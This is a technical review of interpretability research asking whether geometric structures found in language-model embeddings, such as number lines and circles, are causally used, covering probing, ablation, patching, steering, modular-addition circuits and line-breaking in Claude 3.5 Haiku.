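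The same method would help with numbers. Shuffling ranks among numbers with the same digit count preserves any effect of length. If the real ranks give a clearly better score than the shuffled ones, the embeddings must contain some order besides length. High selectivity on an ordinary control task is not enough to show that a model "genuinely encodes" a property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts it, because a code for length alone would also make real ranks easier to learn than random ones.

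### Matching each check to a null hypothesis

Each check tests one null hypothesis, an explanation of the score that doesn't require a number line. A researcher can work through them in the order below, starting with the one that takes the least work.

| Check | Null hypothesis | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Score the probe on held-out items | The probe only fits its training items | Random walks, groups and digit-by-digit codes |
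| Shuffle the ranks and repeat the search over all components and layers | The embeddings are unrelated to rank, and the search found a match by chance | Any arrangement that depends on rank |
| Assign random ranks to values that occur in both training and test data | The probe recognises each value and memorises its label | Codes for length or frequency |
| Shuffle ranks within groups, such as numbers of equal length | The embeddings only distinguish the groups | Smooth curves within groups |
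| Repeat the test on an untrained copy of the model | The order comes from the input's form or the architecture | Anything the model learned in training |
| Leave out one end of the range and compare steps from different parts of the order | Neighbours are similar, but no direction is common to the whole order | A direction for another property that rises with rank |

For the final check, simulated random walks with the same number of items and coordinates show how much the scores vary by chance. Ten digits are too few for this check, because a probe fitted to 0 through 6 leaves only three to predict. The numbers from 0 to 999 work better in models such as Llama 3, which has a single token for each. To keep the number of digits constant, a researcher could fit a probe to 100 through 799, test whether it orders 800 through 999, and compare steps within the hundreds.

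## Whether the model uses the direction that the analysis finds

A number line can pass every check on the embeddings and still have no effect on the model's output. Researchers test for an effect by changing the embeddings while the model is running and observing the output. In some of these experiments, moving the embeddings along the line shifted the model's answers in the same direction. In others, the embeddings had a clear geometric pattern, but the model made little use of it.

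### Why a model may ignore a readable order

Every layer multiplies its input by weight matrices, and a matrix with more inputs than outputs must send some directions to zero. Each layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, contains a block of 3,072 neurons called an MLP. A matrix W converts the neurons' outputs into the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that W must send at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero. A probe on the neurons could find a perfect number line in those dimensions, but the line could not affect the model's later computation.

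The residual stream has fewer of these blind spots because many later components read it, but those components may use a direction for only some tasks. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "deployable" in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and "inert" otherwise. For example, a number line could be deployable when the model compares two numbers but inert when it copies one.

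### Deleting, swapping and pushing

Ablation deletes the information along a direction. If u is the direction, x an embedding and m the average projection on u, the new embedding is

x′ = x − (u·x − m)u.

All items then have the same position along u. If the model needs that position, its answers should get worse.

Ablating a probe's direction may not remove the order information from an embedding. Suppose that y is an item's rank, n is unrelated information with the same variance, and the embedding is (y + n, n). A probe recovers y exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. After that probe's direction is ablated, both coordinates equal y/2 + n, and a new probe can still predict y with an R² of 0.2. The first PLS direction, Xᵀy, lies along the first coordinate, so ablating it leaves only n. In general, ablating the first PLS direction removes all covariance between the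 embeddings and the label on the items used to compute it, so no linear probe can predict those items' labels better than their mean does.

Amnesic probing deals with the problem by repeating the deletion. The researcher fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats guessing. The researcher then measures the model's output. With few items, this can delete too much. Ten digit embeddings differ along at most nine dimensions, so nine deletions can make them identical, and the model then fails because the digits are indistinguishable.

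Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. To patch along u from input A into input B, the researcher computes

x_B′ = x_B + (u·x_A − u·x_B)u,

which gives B the position of A and leaves the rest of B's embedding alone. If the model uses the position, its answer should change to the one that A's value implies. The share of swaps in which this happens is called interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers can also search for the direction that makes the swap work best. *Distributed alignment search*, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes, does this by gradient descent.

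Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the embedding, x′ = x + αu, and tests whether the output changes steadily with α. It is the easiest of the three methods to carry out, but it gives the weakest evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction, because a large α can move the embedding to a value it would never normally take.

All three methods need a comparison with other directions. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions accounts for 0.02% of the variance on average, so deleting it hardly changes the embeddings. Deleting a principal component with 40% of the variance changes them about 1,600 times as much in squared length, so a fair control has to change them by the same amount. Directions computed in the same way from shuffled labels are a useful second control, because they also tend to follow the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The researcher also has to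 score the model's output, whereas Bassi and Tomar scored only a probe.

A lack of effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information, or later layers may restore it from other tokens.

### Moving a birth year

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) tests whether moving the vectors for names along fitted directions changes the numbers a model states. For each of several properties, such as birth year, population and elevation, Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 about 1,000 well-known people or places. They took the vector at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the model, and used PLS to predict the value the model stated, whether or not it was correct. The stated value is the right target if the aim is to explain the model's answers.

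In Llama 2 13B, seven PLS components predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91. Five of the six properties had an R² of at least 0.79, and elevation had 0.43. PLS found nothing predictive when run on shuffled labels or random vectors.

Heinzerling and Inui then pushed the vectors of 100 other names per property along one component at a time, in 80 steps that covered the component's normal range. They applied each push in five neighbouring layers, at up to four tokens around the end of the name, so that the model could not easily undo it. The table gives some of the model's answers for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, with the size of each push shown as a fraction of the largest.

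| Push | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | ρ over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1815 | 1619 | 1902 | 1902 | 1932 | 1941 | 0.91 |
| Component 5 | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1964 | 2012 | 0.98 |

PLS ranks component 1 first because it covaries most with the stated year, but changes along component 5 shift the model's answer more regularly. The best direction for prediction is therefore not always the best for control.

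Comparing the properties with each other shows the same mismatch. Averaged over the 100 names, the rank correlation between the push and the stated value was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest property to decode but one of the easiest to change with a push. Longitude was hard to change even though it was easy to decode, perhaps partly because it wraps around the globe.

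These correlations measure only the order of the answers, not how much they change. The model gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. The first step up raised this to 10 million, and further steps led to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. The correlation was still 0.98. The steps seem to have raised the answer without keeping it within a plausible range for a town.

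The side effects support this reading. Heinzerling and Inui shifted the model's representations of names along the direction for one property and asked about another. In Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7B model it was 0.65 and 0.53, so a "birth year" direction in that model is barely specific to birth years. They suggest that the smaller model uses a shared direction for small and large, which it converts into years, metres or numbers of people depending on the question. Some side effects are reasonable, since moving someone's birth by a century should also move their death (ρ = 0.68).

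The other properties are a useful comparison, but they can't replace random pushes of the same length. A push that only damaged the embedding might also make the model fall back on common numbers. Such damage would be less likely to produce later years for a push one way and earlier years for a push the other way, so the results are good evidence that these directions affect the answers. Russin and colleagues' erasure of a learned rank direction is better evidence that a model ordinarily uses such a direction, because it mainly impaired answers from memory.

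### Noise in a plane of dates

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, asked whether models use curved arrangements as well as straight lines. Their method starts from a proposed shape, such as a circle for the days of the year. It computes the distance dᵢⱼ between each pair of labels on that shape and looks for a linear map W that minimises

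Σ(|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − dᵢⱼ²)².

They then measured how well the distances matched for new items. A circle usually fitted dates best, and a logarithmic line fitted durations.

Their prompts gave dates for three people and asked, for example, who had taken a bus first. In the first layer, they added random noise to the embedding at the end of each date, only within the two-dimensional plane they had found with W. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell as the noise grew. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This comparison is fair only if both kinds of noise had the same length in the model's own coordinates, because converting noise back through the inverse of W can stretch it.

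Even with a perfect control, the result would show less than Tiblias and colleagues claim. Adding noise in a plane that separates the dates makes one date's representation resemble another's. This would cause errors in any model whose task depends on the date, even one that represented the months as twelve unrelated categories. A better test of the circle would be to rotate every date's representation by one month and check whether the model answers questions about May as if they were about June.

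Their second argument is that accuracy tended to be higher on tasks with a closer fit (ρ = 0.51) in the three Llama models that answered better than chance. However, questions about categories, such as seasons, had both much better fits and generally higher accuracy than questions about ordered quantities. Recomputing the correlation within each group from the published averages gives about 0.12 for the 15 results on ordered quantities and −0.04 for the nine on categories. The overall correlation therefore comes mostly from the difference between the two kinds of question, and provides little evidence about whether a closer fit to a circle or line helps a model answer.

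### Graphs learned from a prompt

The evidence against assuming that a model uses the direction comes mainly from orders that first appear in its prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk on the grid, in which each word was next to the one before. After several hundred words, the model assigned most of its probability to valid neighbours, and the words' average embeddings formed a recognisable grid when plotted on their first two principal components. When they arranged words in a ring, the embeddings formed a ring.

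To measure the match, they added up the squared distances between neighbours,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ|hᵢ − hⱼ|²,

where hᵢ is a word's average embedding and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. This energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations and that this allows it to do the task. The timing would be the same if one process produced the geometry early and another produced the predictions later.

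One of their experiments shows how little the largest components can reveal about which directions the model uses. They arranged the days of the week in a new, scrambled ring. PC1 and PC2 still contained the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared on PC3 and PC4. But with enough context, the model predicted neighbours in the new ring.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler mechanism. Some attention heads copy information from each token to the next one. Others, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve the word that followed. Together they follow the rule "if bird followed apple before, predict bird after apple". This always gives a valid neighbour in a random walk, so the model can make correct predictions without using a map.

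The heads that copy from the previous token could also produce the map by accident. They mix each word's embedding with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the result is approximately

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + the mean of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i.

When Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors, PCA produced a clear grid.

The same formula turns unordered vectors into a number line. If five words in a row have perpendicular vectors of length 1, they are all equally far apart before mixing, and each component holds 25% of the variance. After one round of mixing, PC1 holds 74%, and the words lie along it in order, at positions proportional to −1, −0.78, 0, 0.78 and 1. The calculation does not compare the words or use their order.

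Arditi switched off heads in Llama-3.1-8B to see what the model depends on. Ransome (2026) repeated the experiment in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* and also deleted the three-dimensional subspace in which PCA had found the grid. The scores are the total probability the model gave to valid neighbours.

| Experiment | Removed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi | Nothing | About 90% |
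| Arditi | 32 random heads | About 85% |
| Arditi | 32 induction heads | About 40% |
| Arditi | 32 previous-token heads | About 30% |
| Ransome | Nothing | 89.4% |
| Ransome | Random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7% |
| Ransome | Subspace containing the grid | 69.5% |
| Ransome | 32 copying heads | 28% |
| Ransome | 32 copying heads and the subspace | 20% |

Without the induction heads, the grid was still visible but the model made far worse predictions, so a clear grid is not enough for the task. Removing the previous-token heads damaged both the grid and the predictions, as one would expect whether or not the model uses the grid. Arditi acknowledges that the mixing account doesn't explain why the grid appears so late, since the previous-token heads are active from the start.

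Ransome concludes that the grid is a significant part of how the copying heads contribute to performance. The drop of 20 percentage points shows that something in the subspace matters. But a random three-dimensional subspace contains only about 0.07% of a typical vector's squared length, so it is unsurprising that deleting one did not affect the score. The subspace with the grid also separates the 16 words from one another, so deleting it may make them harder to recognise. Deleting other directions along which the words differ just as much would help to show whether the drop comes from losing the grid or from losing differences between the words.

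Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model both copies and infers the graph. They gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on a grid or a ring, then patched the entire vector at the last token from a grid prompt into a ring prompt ending in the same word. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch to the grid), the effect was 0.60 in layer 16 and 0.99 in layer 30. The layer 30 result is almost inevitable because the model computes its next word from this vector, so replacing it near the end of the network replaces the answer, whatever produced it.

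They also found that patching in late layers raised the scores of grid neighbours that the ring prompt had never shown next to the final word. Copying could still explain this, because the grid prompt could have shown those pairs, and the patch would then carry over what the model had copied from that prompt.

Their steering experiment has much better controls. They computed the average difference between vectors from grid and ring prompts, then added multiples of it to new ring prompts. Adding five times the natural difference produced 0.449 of the full switch, compared with 0.019 for random directions of the same length and −0.006 for directions computed from shuffled labels. At the natural size, the effect was only 0.087. The direction can therefore influence predictions, but an ordinary difference along it accounts for less than a tenth of the model's preference. The direction may also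 reflect which words are common, since a grid walk visits the central words, which have more neighbours, more often than the corners.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' version of the energy measure rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt grew. A lower value means a closer match to the graph, so this result counts against their claim that the geometry and the predictions developed together.

### When an order does not carry over to a new task

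Lepori and colleagues tested more directly whether models use the structure that the analysis finds, by giving them another task involving the graph. Some of the graphs were rows of 16 or 25 words, which are effectively number lines. They studied three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model, all open, and confirmed that the embeddings came to match the graphs.

In the first experiment, the walk appeared either in the model's partly written reply, which the model only had to continue, or in the user's message, with a few other tokens between the walk and the prediction. The embeddings matched the graph about equally well in both cases, but the models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first case and struggled in the second.

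In the other experiment, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "move two places along", and had to apply it to another word. The open models mostly did badly, and their best results were around 40% on the smaller grid. For a rule of one place along a row, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would score 52% to 53%. Some models could learn the rules when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, scoring above 75% on the smaller grid.

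This is strong evidence that a recoverable order may not be available for other tasks. However, the words' embeddings matched the graph less well in the examples than in the walk, so the model may have failed partly because the order did not carry over to the tokens where it was needed.

Reasoning models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on the rows, but their accuracy fell sharply on the grids. The researchers had no access to these models' embeddings, so they could not tell whether the models succeeded by using a line inside the model or the reasoning they wrote out.

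### How patching a direction can mislead

Even when patching changes the answer exactly as predicted, the model may not normally use the direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that outputs its input t. Its hidden vector is (t, 0, t), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The network ignores the first coordinate, although a probe could read t from it perfectly. The second coordinate would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so only the third normally carries t to the output.

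Suppose that a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

| Direction patched | New hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal of the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

In the plane of the first two coordinates, the inputs 1 and 5 lie at (1, 0) and (5, 0), so they differ in position along the diagonal only because their first coordinates differ. Giving the input 1 the diagonal position of 5 moves it to (3, 2), which makes the second coordinate nonzero when it is normally 0. The patch therefore works by activating a dormant pathway. Ablation can mislead in the same way. Deleting the diagonal direction changes (t, 0, t) to (t/2, −t/2, t), and the output is then always 0.

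Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a text in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to someone, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name a patch removed, where more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average. Patching the whole MLP in layer 8 removed none of it (−8%), but patching one direction inside the MLP, which they had found by gradient descent, removed 46.7%. When they kept only the part of that direction that W doesn't send to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, and still removed 127.5% in the corresponding test.

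Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that the patches reveal facts about distributed representations, and that a sound method should be able to find them. They also show that the genuine direction in the tiny network, the third coordinate, fails the test. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

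That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, here (0, 2, 1)/√5, which makes the output 5. But the misleading diagonal also gives 5 when scaled to length 1, because only one direction in the network can affect its single output. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish the two directions in this example, though not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles.

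The disagreement about GPT-2 is more substantial. Patching the direction in the MLP changed the model's final choice in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components which each removed half of the model's preference would together reverse it. On either view, if a direction's effect disappears when the researcher patches the whole component, the direction is poor evidence that the component normally carries the information.

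Number lines found by PLS are less prone to this problem than directions found by optimising the output. A dormant coordinate doesn't vary with the label, so its entry in Xᵀy is zero and the first PLS direction leaves it out. Steering along the PLS direction can still cause unusual effects later in the network if the change is too large.

### A test for a given number line

Suppose a researcher has found a line for the numbers 100 to 999 in a model with a single token for each, and wants to know whether the model uses it to compare numbers. The prompt asks whether 342 or 587 is larger. The researcher fits the line to other numbers and prompts, then moves 342 along it in small steps towards the normal position of 700, without changing the rest of its embedding. If the model uses the line for this task, its answer should switch to 342 when 342 passes the position of 587. If the second number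 is 450, the switch should come near 450. If the change only disturbed the model in a general way, or pushed it towards "large", there would be no reason for the switching point to follow the second number like this.

The opposite swap tests whether the model relies on anything else. The researcher keeps 342's position on the line but replaces the rest of its embedding with that of 700. If the model compares only positions, it should still answer that the number is smaller than 587. If it answers as if the number were 700, it is using other features, such as the first digit. If neither swap changes the answer but replacing the whole embedding does, the model probably represents the number's size in more than one form.

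The researcher should make both swaps in the layer where the model first uses the numbers, because attention may already have copied them to later tokens by the layer where the line looks clearest. Moves of the same size along directions fitted to shuffled labels, or along other large principal components, should not make the answer switch at a point that depends on the second number. The researcher can also ask the model to repeat the moved number. If the model still writes "342" but answers that it is larger than 587, the move has changed the number's size in the comparison without changing its identity.

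## Whether the shape of the embeddings identifies the algorithm

The shape of a network's embeddings does not always identify its algorithm. A line suggests subtraction, but a model that clearly uses a number line to compare numbers might instead compare coarse bins. A circle suggests clock arithmetic, but some small networks trained on a single task have almost identical circles in their embeddings and compute their answers differently. Researchers can check this in such small networks because they can compare everything the networks compute with exact formulas.

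### Two algorithms on one circle

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Networks trained on this task often arrange the numbers in a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that start from this circle. Let A and B be the angles of the two numbers to be added, and C the angle of a possible answer.

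The Clock algorithm adds the angles, using

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

This requires multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A transformer can do so through attention, because an attention head multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input. The logit, the network's score for an answer, is then cos(A + B − C), which is highest for the correct answer.

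The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors instead. Their midpoint is

cos((A − B)/2) · (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4. The sum of 9 and 11 is also 8 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 10. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, which it can do with absolute values. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t, so a network can use it to double the midpoint's angle without multiplying anything. The logit is approximately

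|cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C).

The table compares the two algorithms on four sums that equal 8, with 9 as a wrong answer.

| Sum | Clock logit for 8 | Clock logit for 9 | Pizza logit for 8 | Pizza logit for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The Clock algorithm works equally well on all four sums. The Pizza algorithm favours the correct answer by a smaller margin as the two numbers move apart on the circle. It fails on 1 + 7 because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and the midpoint of any two opposite numbers is the centre of the circle, whatever their sum.

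### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 59. In one network they fixed the attention weights at a constant, and in the other they let the network learn them. Both networks' embeddings formed circles, and both scored about 99.8% on a measure of how closely the principal components match waves. The embeddings therefore gave no reason to suspect that the networks used different algorithms. The circles don't follow numerical order. On one circle, 0 and 1 are 17 places apart, so a rank correlation between the numbers and PC1 would be close to zero.

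The first test measured how the logits respond to small changes in each embedding. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either has the same effect. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.99 for the network with constant attention and 0.33 for the one with learned attention. This rules out the Clock for the network with constant attention but doesn't establish the Pizza, because any network that begins by adding the embeddings would give the same result.

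The second test measured whether the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues calculated the logit's standard deviation among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over the differences, and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. This ratio is 0 for an exact Pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with learned attention. The ratio is undefined for an exact Clock algorithm because the correct logit never varies, so a high ratio means only that the network's irregularities don't depend on the difference.

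The most convincing test compared the logits with both formulas. The researchers kept only the two principal components that form one circle, ran the network with constant attention on every pair, and recorded the logits of all 59 answers. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in these logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas share the factor cos(A + B − C), so even the logits of a perfect Pizza have a squared correlation of 8/π² ≈ 0.81 with the Clock formula. A good fit to one algorithm's formula is therefore weak evidence until the alternatives have also been tested. Without the Pizza comparison, the 75% might have been mistaken for evidence of a rough Clock.

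With a single circle, this network was only 32.8% accurate, and it failed at particular differences, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. It normally avoids these failures by combining several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on the others. Its embeddings also contained three extra circles that double every angle and so bring opposite numbers together. Accuracy was 99.7% with only the three main circles and 16.7% with only the three extra ones. The extra circles remained clearly visible, but Zhong and colleagues suspect that they helped early in training and then lost most of their role.

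The architecture predicted the algorithm better than the shape of the embeddings did. As learned attention became stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks may run the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another.

Many networks had no circle. Among the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34% met the researchers' criterion for circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. In one of the networks without a circle, the numbers lay nearly on a line along PC1, in a rearranged order. Zhong and colleagues left its algorithm for future work, so we do not know whether or how the network uses this line for modular addition.

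### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By the theorem, an hour from 0 to 11 can be found from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, if the remainders are 2 and 0, the first limits the hour to 2, 5, 8 or 11 and the second limits it to 0, 4 or 8, so the hour must be 8.

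A network can do this by adding waves that both peak at 8. A wave of period 3 also peaks at 2, 5 and 11, and a wave of period 4 also peaks at 0 and 4. Their sum is 2 at hour 8 and at most 1 at every other hour. The single slow wave in the table above was only 0.13 higher at 8 than at 9.

Since 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller moduli. The networks still use several waves, and each gives its highest scores to a set of numbers close together on its own circle. Only the correct answer is at the peak of every wave. McCracken and colleagues prove that a few randomly chosen waves are usually enough. For a modulus of 59, their bound implies that with five waves, the correct answer scores 5 and there is at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores at least 0.5 lower. For a modulus of 5,900, nine waves give the same chance of a gap of at least 0.9. This is consistent with earlier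 studies, in which networks with trainable embeddings learned between three and seven frequencies.

They also trained networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' architectures. The inputs to most first-layer neurons closely followed a single wave for each number, and in many training settings, the network kept its accuracy when they replaced its neurons with fitted waves. With a modulus of 66, networks tended to use frequencies that divide 66 exactly, as the theorem suggests.

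Several circles in the embeddings are reasonable evidence for "the algorithm" if that means combining several waves and choosing the answer on which they agree. But McCracken and colleagues accept that the Clock and Pizza circuits are very different, and compare them to two programs that do the same search with different data structures. The difference affects the network's behaviour, because a Pizza circuit should give weak answers for opposite numbers, which does not follow from the abstract algorithm.

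The abstract algorithm is also broad enough to cover most ways of adding with waves. A central theorem is that each first-layer neuron responds to a set of numbers close together on its circle. This is true of any neuron whose input follows a wave, since a wave is positive over one stretch of each cycle. The important finding is that the neurons do follow waves, and the evidence for this came from fitting and replacing them. The reply therefore weakens the claim that these networks have nothing in common, but it doesn't answer the objection to inferring a specific circuit from a circle.

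### Equal roles and unequal variance

Networks can also give very different amounts of variance to two features that they use in the same way. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) showed this with a four-layer network trained to report two features of its 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

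The two features have the same role in the last hidden layer, because the output layer calculates each answer as a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the first study, found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance there and the hard feature only about 5%. The first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost nothing of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Beating chance on the hard feature took at least four components.

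The output layer can easily compensate for the difference in variance. If one yes-or-no feature explains ten times as much variance as another, its two values lie about 3.2 times as far apart. A weight 3.2 times as large on the weaker feature makes their effects equal. In Lampinen and colleagues' interventions, pushing the embeddings along either feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature. Only extremely large pushes affected the answer about the other feature. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller push.

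Learning order explains part of the difference. The network learns the easy feature first, and training it on the hard feature first narrowed the difference but didn't eliminate it. The hard feature can also take more forms, because a network can reach the answer through different combinations of the four inputs. The difference disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by every pattern of those inputs. The easy feature also had an advantage before training, since a linear probe could recover it from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. But the variance it explained kept growing long after the network had learned it.

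The variance a feature explains also depends on how often it is present, how many values it can take, and where in the network it is measured. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In transformers, features with more possible values tended to explain more variance near the output, so a rank with twenty values may explain more variance than an equally important yes-or-no property. In transformers that classified strings of brackets, maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the part that processes the input, but the type of the first bracket explained more near the output.

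These biases have no simple correction because they can reverse. Some image networks gave more variance to shape than to colour, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, slightly favoured the feature that was harder to learn.

A number line that explains 5% of the variance in the embeddings can affect a network's output as much as a feature that explains 50%. Interventions don't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually intervene on directions they have already found with PCA or a probe. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong push on one feature can overwhelm the others and make it look like the only cause of an answer.

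Similar embeddings are also weak evidence that two networks use the same algorithm. Some networks trained on several hard features had embeddings more similar to those of networks trained only on easy features than to each other's. The 2025 paper's most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which computes with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is present, but no simple probe could decode it. Such computation is slow, which is one reason to doubt that trained networks work this way.

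### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

The best evidence that geometry can help to explain an algorithm comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that continues such a text has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit, even though its input tokens come with no character counts. When Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

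A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last break with an R² of 0.985, which many studies would report as a number line. But the average vectors for each count from 1 to 150 followed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to explain 95% of their variance. The probe's accuracy did not reveal this curve. If the counts are spread evenly, an R² of 0.985 means a typical error of about 5 characters. A probe that treated the counts as 150 separate categories, without assuming a line, also had a typical error of 5 characters.

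The curve helps the model to compare the count with the line width, which it stores at earlier line breaks. An attention head compares a vector x at the current token with a vector y at an earlier one by computing

(W_Q x) · (W_K y),

where W_Q and W_K are the head's weight matrices. If the count i and the width k each lay on a straight line through the origin, the result would be proportional to i·k. It would keep growing with both numbers instead of peaking where they match. Now suppose that both lie on a circle, with θ as the angle between successive counts. If the head rotates the count forward by ε steps, the result is

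cos((i + ε − k)θ),

which is largest when the width is ε more than the count. The head then responds when about ε characters remain.

To check whether the model does this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the probe directions for counts and widths by the heads' matrices. In certain heads, but not in a random head from the same layer, each count lined up with a slightly larger width. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the model combines heads with different offsets. The shape alone couldn't have shown that the model uses this method, because attention could instead have copied the width to the current token for a later layer to subtract the count. A model can do that with straight number lines.

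The researchers traced the count to the first two layers, where several heads estimate it from the number of tokens since the last break and correct for token length. The predictions from five heads in the first layer had an R² of 0.93, and those from eleven heads across the first two layers had 0.97.

To decide whether to break the line, the model has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, the average vectors for these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a plane can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this plane gave a place with a line break a higher score than a place without one about 91% of the time.

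Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count by deleting the count's subspace in an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They compared this only with deleting random subspaces of the same dimension, which is a weak control. In a more precise intervention, they replaced the average vector for the true count of 42 with those for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Changing only the six main dimensions was enough. They obtained similar results for the number of characters remaining.

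The researchers also used their account to find an error they would not have predicted from the shape. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend instead to "@@", which marks the start of a section in lists of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, the model became much less likely to break the line correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the few with large effects came mostly from code. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to have larger effects.

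The evidence differs from step to step:

| Step | Geometry | Weights and attention | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the characters so far | Head outputs add up to a curve | Attention patterns and output matrices of individual heads | Deleting the count's subspace and substituting other counts |
| Measure the line width | Widths lie on a similar curve | Heads attend from one line break to the previous one | Inserting "@@" |
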